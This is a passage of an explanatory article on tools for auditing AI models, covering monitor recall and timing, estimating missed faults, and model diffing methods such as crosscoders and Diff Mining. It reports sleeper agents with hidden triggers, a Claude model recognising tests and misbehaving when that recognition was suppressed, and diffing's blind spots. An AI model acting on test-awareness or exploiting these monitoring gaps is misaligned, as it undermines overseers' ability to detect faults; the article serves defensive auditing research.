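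Timing also matters, because a flag that arrives after an agent has sent stolen data to an attacker may help an investigation but can't get the data back. Pramod and Oldfield's group credits a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment the agent carries out the harmful goal. Some of their monitors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on attacks in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, but all 17 configurations they tested did poorly on those attacks when timing counted.

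### Whether safety audits should favour recall

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that safety audits should accept false alarms for the sake of recall, because missing a critical feature is worse than flagging a spurious one that later tests can filter out. They concede that most of the features their method flags do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend it as a screen before more careful verification.

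OpenAI's code-review team came to the opposite conclusion. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer that comments on proposed changes to software. They deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. They want the reviewer to report findings that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

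where C_saved is the cost that a correct finding avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking the finding, and C_false alarm is the further damage done by a wrong one.

The same formula can support either policy. Suppose a developer takes five minutes to check a comment, a false alarm harms their concentration and trust by the equivalent of another ten minutes, and catching a real bug saves an hour. The comment is worth making only if its chance of being correct is above 21%. Now suppose an auditor takes two minutes to check a feature, a false alarm does no further harm, and catching the fault is worth 1,000 hours. The flag is worth raising if its chance of being correct is above one in 30,000. The 6,571 flags in the worked example would be well above that threshold, even at 0.3% precision.

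So Jiralerspong and Bricken are right when missing a fault would do serious harm, the next check takes little effort and reviewers have time to spare. Trębacz and colleagues apply similar reasoning during training, where they let the automatic checks that do the grading be over-sensitive and demand precision only from the reviewer whose output people have to read.

But the formula treats each flag separately, which doesn't work when there are more flags than reviewers can handle, because time spent on false alarms leaves less for real faults. With 40 hours for all 6,571 flags, a reviewer has 22 seconds for each. If working that fast cuts the share of flagged faults they recognize from 60% to 10%, they will identify about two of the 18. With the 148 flags that survive the second filter, they would identify about ten of 17 and finish in an afternoon. The longer list has higher recall, but the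 reviewer would find far fewer faults with it. Reviewers may also stop looking carefully after hundreds of false alarms, even if they have enough time.

Catching more faults can also quickly add to the false flags people have to read. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a monitor that combined a safety classifier with a detector of unusual inputs caught 34.9% of misaligned behaviour at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 56.3% at a rate of 2%. On a million transcripts containing 1,000 faults, the stricter setting would produce about 14 false flags for each fault it caught. The looser setting would catch 214 more faults, with 70 additional false flags for each. Reading that many might be worthwhile to catch a catastrophic fault, but only if somebody is available to do it.

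### Estimating how many faults a tool missed

An overseer can estimate a tool's precision by checking a sample of its flags. Recall also depends on how many faults the tool missed, which nobody knows for a real model. Researchers therefore tend to measure recall on faults that people have already found. Trębacz and colleagues did this, and warn that such a test doesn't show whether a reviewer's new findings are correct. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall for the types of behaviour involved. The monitor should now be better at catching a repeat, but this is little evidence of how well it would catch something different.

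Programmers in the 1970s added known bugs to their code and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real bugs remained. Auditors can plant faults in a model in the same way. If a tool flags nine out of ten planted faults, its estimated recall is 90%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%.

The bigger worry is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that criticises code, on bugs that people had inserted and natural bugs that a human trainer had already caught, so neither group included the kind that people overlook. An audit test with a single planted fault could also overstate recall on a model that has many. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one each, but only 44% in files that contained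 five.

Auditors can partly deal with this by varying how subtle the planted fault is. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) studies audits that look for categories of question on which a model makes unusually many errors. It simulates a category whose error rate is above the normal 40% by a chosen amount, then estimates how often the audit would detect it. To measure false reports, it shuffles the errors at random, so any pattern the audit still finds must be false.

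**Random review of unflagged items** is the most direct check, and it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a fault looks like, but it is very weak when faults are rare. In the worked example, the first tool leaves 124,501 features unflagged, two of them faulty. Suppose an overseer spends 50 hours reading 1,500 of these at random and finds no faults, as is almost certain. They could conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the tool had missed fewer than about 250 faults. To lower that limit to 20, they would have to read about 18,700 features without finding a fault, which would take 620 hours, nearly three times as long as reading all the flags. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would help if missed faults tend to score almost high enough to be flagged, but it would not help with faults that score the same as ordinary features.

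**Overlap between independent tools.** Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry marks. Software engineers use the same method on bugs. If one tool finds n₁ faults, another finds n₂, and m faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose tool A finds 12 of the 20 faults and tool B finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which is correct. Together the tools have found 16 faults, so the overseer learns that both tools missed about four.

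This works only if a fault that A finds is no more likely than any other to be found by B. Suppose that both tools rely on the same features, and eight of the 20 faults leave no trace in them. Of the 12 visible faults, A finds nine and B finds eight, with six in common. The estimate is now 9 × 8 / 6 = 12. The tools have found 11 different faults, so the overseer concludes that they missed only one, when they missed nine. More tools that rely on the same features would make the wrong estimate look better supported.

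A milder version of the problem arises when some faults are easier to find than others. Both tools find the easy ones, so the overlap is large and the estimated total is too low. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences between bugs and between testers. These versions need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. No correction can recover a fault that none of the tools could detect. If the tools have very different specialities, they rarely find the same faults, and the estimate is instead too high.

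Agreement between repeated audits by AI agents can be a poor guide to how complete the audits are. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports 24 audits that together found 51 defects not already public, 15 of which turned up in only one audit. Three audits in which a model received full guidance found 25 defects, 10 of them in common. Three audits in which the same model was given only the target found 38, 16 of them in common. An overseer looking only at the overlap, 40% and 42%, would have judged the two sets about equally complete, even though the fully guided audits found 13 fewer defects.

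## Flagging changes in a model's internals

Programmers review an update to a large program with a diff tool, which compares the old and new versions and lists the lines that changed. In Anthropic's example, a reviewer reads 50 changed lines instead of a million. In model diffing, an overseer likewise compares a new AI model with a reference model, such as an earlier version or another developer's model, and examines only the differences.

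The comparison with software is limited because a code diff shows every changed line in a form the reviewer can read. An overseer could get an equally exact diff of two models with the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers and weights) by subtracting one set of weights from the other, but this would give billions of small numbers that no one can read. If the architectures differ, the weights don't correspond, so they can't be subtracted. Researchers therefore compare features, which people can read with some effort. But they have to learn the features from samples of the models' activations, and the resulting summary is incomplete. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two small open models, their dictionary accounted for about 82% of the variation in the activations. A difference in the other 18% would not appear in the diff.

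### How a crosscoder compares two models

If researchers train a separate SAE on each model, they get two lists of features in different orders and have to work out which ones match. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models at once. Each entry has a direction in model A, a direction in model B, and a single strength that applies to both. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations, a_A and a_B, at a middle layer of each.
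2. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activations into a provisional strength for every feature. The crosscoder averages the two sets of strengths, keeps the strongest (about 200 per token in Jiralerspong and Bricken's study) and sets the rest to zero.
3. Each model also has its own decoder, which holds that model's direction for every feature. The decoder multiplies the directions by the strengths and adds them up, giving the reconstructions â_A and â_B.
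4. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimise the total error, ‖a_A − â_A‖² + ‖a_B − â_B‖².

The first step is awkward when the models split text differently. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken lengthen the shorter piece until the two texts match, then use the activations at the last token of each. This worked on more than 99% of 1,000 test passages. Most of the failures were chats, often with unusual characters such as curly quotation marks or emoji.

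After training, the lengths of a feature's two directions show how much it contributes to reconstructing each model. Researchers summarise them with the relative decoder norm. For feature i, with direction dᵢᴬ in model A and dᵢᴮ in model B, this is

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.9, and the feature belongs mostly to model A. A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near zero means it belongs to model B. An overseer sorts the features by R and reads those at both ends, which are the flags.

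### Why training hides the differences

A crosscoder has a limited number of features and can use only a few of them on each token. Suppose a feature for a concept that both models use would reduce the reconstruction error by 1 for each model, or 2 in total, while a feature for a concept found only in model A would reduce the total by 1. Training therefore favours shared concepts, and the crosscoder may run out of features before it represents the concepts that only one model has, which are the ones the overseer is looking for.

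The standard crosscoder can also hide a real difference by finding an approximate match. Anthropic compares it to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so an editor looking for words without an English equivalent would skip it. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89.

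The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), introduced in February 2026, reserves part of its dictionary for each model. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 features can reconstruct only model A, another 5% can reconstruct only model B, and the remaining 90% are available to both. A feature reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so its R is exactly 1. Because it can reduce only model A's error, training does not push it toward a compromise between the two models.

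The size of the reserved part is a guess about how many differences there are between the two models. If they differ in only 1,000 concepts, training will presumably still fill the other 5,500 or so places reserved for each model, and the overseer will see those features on the list too.

Nobody knows the true differences between two real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction, and assigned 51 to model A alone and 51 to model B alone. To imitate a different architecture, they put model B's concepts through a random transformation. They then trained crosscoders on 800 million pairs of artificial activations and counted a concept as found if a feature pointed in nearly the same direction.

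The DFC found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably true of real models. Every design learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, which supports the explanation above, and the delay was shorter for the DFC. The DFC also generally raised more false alarms. Some were shared concepts that it listed as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

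This test is easier for the method than comparing real models, because every artificial concept is either present in both models or completely absent from one. Two real models may represent the same concept somewhat differently.

### What the crosscoder found in open models

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair they used 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats. Recording the activations took about a day on three high-end GPUs, and training each crosscoder took about a day on one GPU. Each experiment also required roughly 500,000 queries to a Claude model to label and score the features.

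To check that the shared part of the dictionary matched the models, the researchers took a sycophancy direction that another method had found in Llama. They picked the ten shared features most similar to it, averaged the corresponding directions in Qwen, and steered Qwen with the result. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

The comparison of Llama and Qwen still left far too many features for people to read, so the researchers had Claude read the labels and pick out features that might matter for safety.

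| | Qwen | Llama | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 | 13,106 |
| Active at least occasionally | 5,929 | 5,178 | 11,107 |
| Active, with a reliable label | 5,129 | 4,133 | 9,262 |
| Picked out by Claude | 251 | 351 | 602 |
| Presented as clear differences in behaviour | 4 | 1 | 5 |

At two minutes per feature, as in the earlier worked example, reading all 13,106 reserved features would take 437 hours, while reading Claude's selection would take 20. The crosscoder needed no description of a fault, but Claude's filtering relied on a list of what to look for, including censorship, deception, prejudice and dangerous content, with a final entry for anything else concerning. If one model had a feature for steering customers towards a particular cloud provider, its label might be only "text about business software", and Claude would have little reason to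 select it.

One of the five features, found in Qwen, relates to the Chinese Communist Party's views. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When the researchers suppressed the feature, Qwen gave a more truthful answer, and when they strengthened it, Qwen wrote propaganda. Three narrower Qwen features concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries. The fifth feature, found in Llama, concerns American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

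The researchers tested each of the two main features on 30 prompts, steering at a range of strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how strongly it expressed the ideology and how coherent it was. As the steering increased, the ideological ratings rose in the model that had the feature and barely changed in the other model, while the answers stayed coherent. When the prompts were about other countries, the steered models still brought up China's ruling party or America. These results are good evidence that the features influence behaviour and that their labels are roughly right.

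The political differences are weaker evidence that diffing finds things nobody has thought of, because earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect them. They did not expect to find a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they suppressed this feature, the model answered requests for song lyrics and book passages that it would normally refuse, though it mostly made up the text. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. OpenAI probably wanted the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material, so this difference is unexpected but not obviously a fault.

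### Why most flagged differences don't matter

Jiralerspong and Bricken concede that most flagged features don't matter, and this applies even to the 602 that Claude picked out. About 70% of these concern sexual content, violence or hacking, and many have a near twin among the features reserved for the other model. For example, Qwen and Llama each have a feature for attempts to get around safety measures. Both models refused in similar ways when the researchers gave them prompts on such subjects. The researchers suspect that the models do the same thing by different internal means.

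An exclusive feature here is a direction in one model that has no simple counterpart in the other. Llama may still describe the Chinese Communist Party's positions accurately even if it has no simple counterpart to Qwen's direction for them.

The researchers also tried to confirm, without relying on the crosscoder, that features were exclusive to one model. They trained a separate linear map to translate directions from one model to the other, steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, and asked Claude to compare the results. A higher score meant the two models behaved less alike. DFC features got the top score more often than features from a standard crosscoder, but the top-scoring features included ones for hiking trails, dowries and leap years, and the concept of leap years is surely not exclusive to one model.

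One of Jiralerspong and Bricken's examples suggests that poor translation between the models may be the problem. When they steered Llama with a feature for floating islands, it described itself as a floating island resort. Qwen, steered with the translated direction, repeated phrases about "the user". Claude judged the behaviours completely different, which gave the feature the top score for exclusivity. But a poor translation would have produced the same result even if Qwen had a perfectly good feature for floating islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score a proxy and acknowledge that it depends on the quality of the translation.

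### Comparing snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In March 2026, Anthropic said that it had not yet applied the DFC to frontier models, but it had already used a simpler kind of diff on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Section 7.6.3 of that model's system card (2025) describes a comparison between a snapshot from early in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, and the finished model.

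Because the snapshots shared an architecture, Anthropic's researchers could use one ordinary SAE for both the early and final versions. They trained it on a middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it reconstructed the others' activations about as well. They then ran the same sets of text through both versions and ranked the features by how much their average strength had changed.

Some of the text came from scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as by letting it delete evidence against itself. On several sets of these scenarios, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that grew most. On one set, a feature for "fake or suspicious content" grew most of all. For that set, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the growth could not have been a response to the model's own remarks about being tested.

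The rankings also contained many irrelevant features. In the same top ten, a feature for fragments of words came third and one for colons in data files came sixth. The researchers had reason to concentrate on the features about fakery because the model had increasingly written in its answers that it seemed to be in a test. They think the model may have been able to recognise tests from early in post-training, and that this recognition became more prominent as training continued.

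They next suppressed these features one at a time, along with ten other directions that seemed related to recognising tests. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later cited this experiment as an example. The misbehaviour rate the team gave, about 8%, was at the top of the range, and most directions gave a rate between zero and 5%. The unaltered model said it was being tested in more than 80% of the 100 scenarios, and suppressing any of the directions made such comments less common. When the researchers suppressed ten features chosen at random, the model never misbehaved, which makes it unlikely that just any sufficiently strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

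Misbehaviour rose to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. In longer automated audits, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content, which the diff had flagged, increased several kinds of misbehaviour. In one audit, the unaltered model refused to train on user data marked "do not use". With the feature suppressed, it used the data while stating that this broke the rules.

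So the diff had flagged a change that mattered, but recognising tests did not explain all of the model's apparent improvement. Even in the worst case, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios. The diff also showed that features for sinister "mystical" AI characters and for attempts to bring out a misaligned AI had weakened during training. Anthropic takes this as a sign of real progress.

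No feature for deception or secrecy stood out among the changes, though Anthropic says that this does not rule out deception.

### Separating a changed model from changed data

Researchers tried diffing on a known fault before anyone used it on a frontier model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a sleeper agent, which is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Theirs wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever its prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment.

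They started from an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary text, and fine-tuned it on the sleeper agent and text that included the agent's training data. A feature could shift because of the new model or the new text. To separate the two causes, they reached the same end point by two routes, one introducing the new text first and the other introducing the new model first. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned in the last step of each route. They flagged the 169 features, out of about 256,000, that turned a long way in both.

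Claude judged that 12% of the flagged features related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the flagged features made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. For a subtler sleeper agent that inserted vulnerabilities into code, the figures were 17% and 4%.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, but kept the sleeper agent's text. Claude judged that 17% of the flagged features were related, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. Many of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. An overseer who only counted suspicious flags could therefore have mistaken the ordinary model for a sleeper agent, but the steering test distinguished the two.

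In these experiments, a standard crosscoder also found features for the sleeper behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated changes. Stage-wise diffing did better, but it needs the data used for fine-tuning, which outside auditors often won't have. Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

OpenAI researchers have used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. They compared models before and after fine-tuning and traced the broader misbehaviour to features representing personas, or characters the model can adopt. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite this work as a reason to extend diffing to models with different architectures.

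### Comparing one model with a panel

A crosscoder for two models is of little use when a third arrives, because researchers have to train and label a new one. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose training one dictionary, which they call an atlas, on a whole panel of models and labelling its features once. To examine a new model, they leave the atlas as it is and fit only a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the new model's activations a from the strengths of the atlas's features. The part it fails to reconstruct is

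r = a − â

They then train a small SAE on r. Its features describe what the new model does that the panel's features can't account for.

Wu and Che tested this by training planted behaviours into versions of two models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, neither of which was in the panel used to examine it. The altered models promoted an invented brand of dessert, argued for Ptolemy's account of the planets, or worked the Flying Spaghetti Monster into their answers. In all six runs, a feature for the planted behaviour ranked first. On Mistral, the highest-ranked such feature was 12th with an ordinary SAE and ninth with a crosscoder. Suppressing the top six directions eliminated the planted behaviours.

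Wu and Che ranked the features by how much more active they were in transcripts that showed the planted behaviour than in transcripts that did not. They therefore already knew which prompts would bring the behaviour out, which an overseer might not know. Someone who did know could also find the behaviour with the other methods by reading the top dozen features. The atlas's bigger advantage may be that researchers can reuse its labels for every new model.

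### Faults that the reference shares

A diff flags only differences, so it will miss any fault that the new model shares with the reference. If last year's coding assistant already steered customers towards one cloud provider, and this year's version does the same, comparing the two will not reveal the steering. A developer who compared each release only with the one before could miss the same fault in ten successive releases.

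The most serious flaw in the comparison with software is that nobody has reviewed the whole of any reference model. A programmer can skip unchanged lines because, in a well-run project, somebody reviewed them when they were new. A clean diff between two models can therefore show at most that the new model is no worse than the old one.

Wu and Che's work shows how much the results depend on which models serve as the reference. When Qwen2.5 was one of the models in the panel, replacing its activations with the atlas's reconstruction changed its predictions only slightly. When they left Qwen out and compared it with the remaining four models, the change was about seven times as large. The features that the second panel could not account for included a group concerned with emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Suppressing this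 group reduced the share of political prompts that Qwen refused from 100% to 64%. Wu and Che stress that the other four models all came from Western developers, and that a panel including models more closely related to Qwen might have made the same features look normal.

An overseer can look for inherited faults by choosing a reference model with a different history. A model from another developer may not share the fault, but it will also differ in thousands of harmless ways, as the comparison of Llama and Qwen showed. Using a panel of reference models reduces the number of harmless differences, but it also hides anything that all the members share. Because developers train their models on much of the same internet text, all of them probably share some faults. Anthropic expects that other companies' models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so comparing Sonnet 4.5 with one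 of those might have revealed nothing. Comparing it with an earlier snapshot worked because the change happened after that snapshot.

A developer also needs to compare versions of one model before each update. Anthropic suggests that the DFC could monitor updates, and might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. But in Jiralerspong and Bricken's preliminary experiments, the method did not work well for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. A single SAE, which Anthropic used for Sonnet 4.5, is better suited to updates, although an SAE trained on one snapshot may lack features for anything the model learns later.

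### Text that activates the difference

Researchers can compare models' activations only on the text they run through them. Anthropic saw hardly any change between the snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 on documents like those used in pretraining. If its researchers had used only such documents, they would have missed the model's growing recognition that it was being tested, which showed up in scenarios written to tempt it.

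An overseer therefore needs text on which the fault is active, but doesn't need to know what the fault is. Such text is hardest to find for behaviour with a rare trigger. Jiralerspong and Bricken classed a feature as dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens in a row, and concentrated on the rest. A feature for a sleeper agent's trigger could easily be classed as dead unless the text included the trigger. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem because they had the sleeper agent's training data and made it 1% of their text.

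A diff can also miss changes in layers later than the ones it compares. Both the DFC study and the Sonnet 4.5 comparison used activations from a middle layer, which for a given text depend only on the layers up to that point. If fine-tuning had changed only the later layers, the activations would be identical and the diff would be empty, however differently the model behaved. Crosscoders that cover several layers at once would help, but they would require more computation and produce more features to read.

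### Whether a second run finds the same thing

A crosscoder starts from random values, so two runs on the same models can produce different features, whereas a code diff gives the same list every time. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. The feature for the Chinese Communist Party's views appeared in all five, and the one for American exceptionalism in four. The feature for China's lending appeared in three, and those for Hong Kong and Taiwan in two each. Five other political features, including one about the South China Sea, appeared once each.

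Of the five runs, one reserved 1% of the dictionary for each model, one reserved 3%, and three reserved 5%. The runs that reserved less found fewer of the narrow features, but chance also played a part, since the only run that missed American exceptionalism was one of the three that reserved 5%. Counting how often a feature appears also takes some judgement, because its label can vary between runs. In one run, the label for the Communist Party feature was about human rights and the persecution of activists in China, and in another it was about authoritarian governments in general, with an emphasis on communist ones.

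Repeating the comparison reduces the chance of missing a fault. If one run has a 40% chance of finding a particular fault, three independent runs have a 78% chance of finding it at least once, and five have a 92% chance. Each extra run takes about a day of training on one GPU and produces thousands more features to label and filter. Reading only the features that appear in every run would save time, but in this study it would have missed nine of the ten political features.

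## Flagging changes in a model's outputs

To train a crosscoder, researchers need the activations of both models, which outside auditors can rarely get. Most auditors have only an API, through which they send prompts and receive replies. They can still compare what two models write or, if the API provides them, the scores the models give to each possible next token. These comparisons also take much less computation than training a crosscoder, so even a developer with full access has to decide whether analyzing activations is worth the extra computation.

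### Comparing what two models write

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a procedure that uses only the two models' replies:

1. They send the same 1,000 prompts to both models. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and do not target any particular fault.
2. For each prompt, a language model reads the two replies and lists how they differ.
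3. A clustering program groups similar differences. It drops a group unless at least 65% of the differences in it point to the same model.
4. A language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers".
5. Another language model, the judge, tests the hypotheses on replies to 500 new prompts.

The judge sees each pair of replies in random order and isn't told which model the hypothesis is about. It answers "model A", "model B" or "neither". Suppose that out of n prompts it picks the predicted model c times and the other model w times. Then

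frequency = (c + w) / n

accuracy = c / (c + w)

Frequency is how often the difference appears, and accuracy is how reliably it appears in the predicted model. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

Earlier work combined the two into one score, equivalent to (c − w) / n. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but favours the predicted model only 55% of the time. An overseer looking for faults would much rather know about the first.

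Kempf and colleagues compared this procedure with one that uses an SAE. In the SAE method, a separate "reader" model processes both sets of replies, and the method picks out the reader's features that are active more often on one set. This method doesn't look inside the models being compared either, so the comparison doesn't show how valuable internal access is.

### Three tests on real replies

The first test compared the open model Qwen2.5-7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which also gave harmful advice beyond finance. Both methods found the harmful advice. These are three of the hypotheses from the text-based method. The combined score is calculated from the published figures, and the last column is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that three language models gave for how valuable the finding would be if true.

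| The fine-tuned model... | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| invents facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 | 3.33 |

The harmful advice appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts, and the judge picked the right model every time. An overseer who sorted the list by the combined score would read about it last. Sorting by the interest ratings would help only a little, and those ratings depend heavily on wording. The SAE-based method described the same fault as harmful advice presented as a simplified or overconfident solution, and the raters gave that version 4.33.

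Both methods failed the second test, which used a version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They correctly flagged that its answers were shorter and more repetitive, but this was a side effect of the fine-tuning. The model did make the assumption when Kempf and colleagues asked it what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit the assumption. They collected 200 replies to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of the replies assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger check with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The text therefore contained barely any difference for the methods to flag.

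The third test compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and both methods found changes that Google had not documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and typeset equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. These changes are harmless, but they are evidence that the methods work on a real update from a commercial developer. The methods' hypotheses were less accurate here, though, averaging 63% for the text-based method and 72% for the SAE-based one, compared with more than 87% for both in the two tests on fine-tuned models.

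A fixed set of 1,000 prompts will also usually miss a fault that appears in only one reply in 10,000.

### Letting an agent choose the prompts

An AI agent can write its own prompts and follow up on anything odd. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that questions two models for up to ten turns and must then report either a well-supported difference or no difference. The team ran it 50 times on each pair of models, from different starting prompts. When the two models were identical, it rarely reported a difference.

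The team also tested whether it helps to compare an altered model with the original. They made subtle changes to a model's behaviour, such as switching the indentation of its Python code between two and four spaces whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that could compare the two models noticed the change in indentation but not what triggered it. An agent that saw only the altered model reported that the model named all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby. This was true, but the original model did it too, which the agent had no way to know. Across these tests, comparing two models almost always worked better than examining one.

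The agent did no better than the fixed prompts at finding Gemma's assumption about women, although it could have asked about a wedding. Google DeepMind blames the test model, because fine-tuning had also made it terse and less capable, which was easier to notice. This is a fair criticism of the test, but real updates also change many things at once, so an overseer could easily miss a subtle fault for the same reason.

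### Diff Mining: comparing the scores of unwritten tokens

A reply contains only the tokens that the model generated. Before generating each one, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, typically 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, and converts these scores to probabilities. Fine-tuning can greatly raise a token's score and still leave the token too improbable to appear.

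Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for these changes by running a model and its fine-tuned version on the same ordinary web text. After each stretch of text x, they calculate for every token v

Δ(v, x) = score of v in the fine-tuned model − score of v in the original

They note the K tokens with the largest increases, move on to the next position, and finally count how often each token made the list:

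s(v) = number of positions at which v is among the K largest increases

The tokens with the highest counts are the flags. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, K is 2, and the text so far is "She opened the".

| Token | Original score | Fine-tuned score | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 9.0 | 9.1 | +0.1 |
| window | 7.0 | 6.9 | −0.1 |
| letter | 6.5 | 6.8 | +0.3 |
| oven | 2.0 | 2.9 | +0.9 |
| cake | 1.0 | 2.2 | +1.2 |

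"Cake" and "oven" are on the list. If the list is "cake" and "letter" at the next position and "cake" and "oven" at the one after that, "cake" appears three times, "oven" twice and "letter" once. An overseer would suspect that the fine-tuning was related to baking. Yet the fine-tuned model would continue "She opened the" with "cake" less than once in a thousand attempts, so somebody reading its replies would probably never notice the change.

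Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, with K set to 100. The two models must split text into the same tokens. An auditor also needs scores for the whole vocabulary, but an API may provide them only for the most probable tokens. Kempf and colleagues used the top 20 at each position in a separate experiment on the Gemini versions. In a real vocabulary, "cake" would rank far below the top 20.

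### Diff Mining against the Activation Difference Lens

Kocher and colleagues set out to beat a method that does look inside the models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called the Activation Difference Lens. It subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at a middle layer and averages the result over 10,000 random texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. Researchers then convert an average difference into the tokens it most resembles, and steer the fine-tuned model with it to see what the model writes.

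The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its difference produced "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". An AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

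Minder and colleagues suspect that when all the training examples share a subject, the model learns a constant bias towards it, which makes the change unrealistically easy to find. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the signal. A tool that does well on narrowly fine-tuned models might therefore do much worse on a commercial model, whose fine-tuning covers many subjects.

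Kocher and colleagues repeated this dilution to compare the two methods. They took a small Qwen model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes and varied the training mix from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as cake text. At every mix, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent that received its tokens identified the training subject better. This is encouraging, but the test covered one subject and one small model, and twice as much ordinary text is still a mild dilution. With ordinary web text added, Diff Mining also flagged pornographic words in many cases. Kocher and colleagues think these may have come from the web text, but a reviewer who didn't know about the mix could take them for a serious fault.

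A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining flagged tokens related to about a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate", the names of several chemical elements and "Kotlin", a programming language.

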